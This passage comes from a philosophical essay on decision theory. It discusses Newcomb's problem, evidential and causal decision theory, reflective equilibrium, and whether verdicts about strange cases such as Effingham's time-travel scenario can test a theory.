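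Neal's case can still help people who haven't settled on a theory. Someone who one-boxes only because she feels the predictor has seen into her mind may find that she would take both boxes in Toronto, and then has to explain the difference. Neal suspects that some people would take one box even there. An experimenter could find out how many by giving the same participants both versions. The results would show how much of one-boxing's appeal comes from the idea of a personal prediction, but not whether one-boxing is rational.

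### Reasoning from verdicts to principles

All four arguments use a verdict about a case to support or reject a general theory. Some critics think this gets justification backwards. Suppose a friend hasn't worked out the odds in a complicated dice game, but it seems obvious to her that she should bet, so she concludes that the odds must be in her favour. Her confidence in the bet can't justify her beliefs about the dice, because those beliefs were supposed to justify the bet.

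According to these critics, decision theorists make a similar mistake when they accept a theory because it implies that you should smoke in one case and cooperate with a copy of yourself in another. Judging that you should cooperate means judging that there are good reasons to cooperate, and the judgement doesn't add another reason. On this view, a theorist may use a case to discover a possible reason, such as "my copy is certain to choose as I do", but must then ask whether that reason is convincing in itself.

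The usual defence of arguing from cases is *reflective equilibrium*, a method in which we adjust our principles and our judgements about cases to fit each other until the two agree. Neither has automatic priority. The exam case shows why this is attractive. The rule "choose the act that does better in every state" sounds compelling in the abstract, and most people see that it needs a restriction only when they consider a student who uses it to justify not studying.

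Critics can accept this example because, once we notice the problem, we can justify the verdict by pointing out that studying raises the chance of passing. The disagreement matters most when people are confident in a verdict but can't find a reason for it. Defenders of the method can say that the verdict may reflect a reason nobody has yet put into words. Critics reply that we trust unexplained hunches from people who get feedback, such as experienced doctors, but nobody gets feedback on whether it was rational to cooperate with a copy.

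The critics seem right that an unexplained verdict deserves limited weight, particularly in cases as strange as these. But their advice wouldn't end the dispute between EDT and CDT, because both sides can already state their reasons. Horwich concluded that familiar cases couldn't settle it and tried to do so with general considerations instead. He objected that CDT is more complicated than EDT, has an arbitrary bias about time, allows situations in which every available act is irrational, and separates what we ought to do from what we ought to hope for.

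Causal decision theorists don't all see these as faults. Every act in Death in Damascus may look irrational under CDT, but a theorist can reply that indecision is the rational state. Gallow concludes from Newcomb's problem that you should sometimes be distressed to learn that you are choosing rationally, and Horwich considers something very close to this a reason to reject CDT. People can disagree about which principles are compelling, just as they disagree about whether to take one box or both.

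### Whether Newcomb cases can test a theory at all

Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, argue that Newcomb cases can't serve as tests of decision theories. Each side is irrational by the other's standards, and neither can offer a reason that counts under the other's standards. A one-boxer may ask why two-boxers aren't rich, but a two-boxer can ask why one-boxers aren't *richer*, since each one-boxer left $1,000 behind. Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare such exchanges to two people calling each other idiots. The questions may embarrass an opponent, but they don't give her a reason to change her mind.

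They reach the same conclusion about stranger cases that other philosophers have offered as tests. Nikk Effingham imagines that his future self arrives, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the future, but if you tricked the present Effingham into believing that a war had happened, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back in time, his report would be false and everyone else would survive.

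Effingham thinks you should do this. He thinks a follower of CDT should act here as EDT recommends, though she may have her own causal reasons for doing so. Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that she can coherently refuse and keep both her theory and its usual advice. They think people who miss out on money in a Newcomb case may look absurd, but that this doesn't make them irrational.

Their conclusion is convincing as a reply to anyone who hopes that another variant of Newcomb's problem will convert a committed opponent, but it is too strong as a claim about everything such cases can do. Defenders of EDT responded to the smoking lesion by saying much more about self-knowledge, and causal decision theorists responded to Egan's cases by studying deliberation and proposing new theories. In both instances, people changed their account of a theory because it seemed to contradict a judgement they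 shared.
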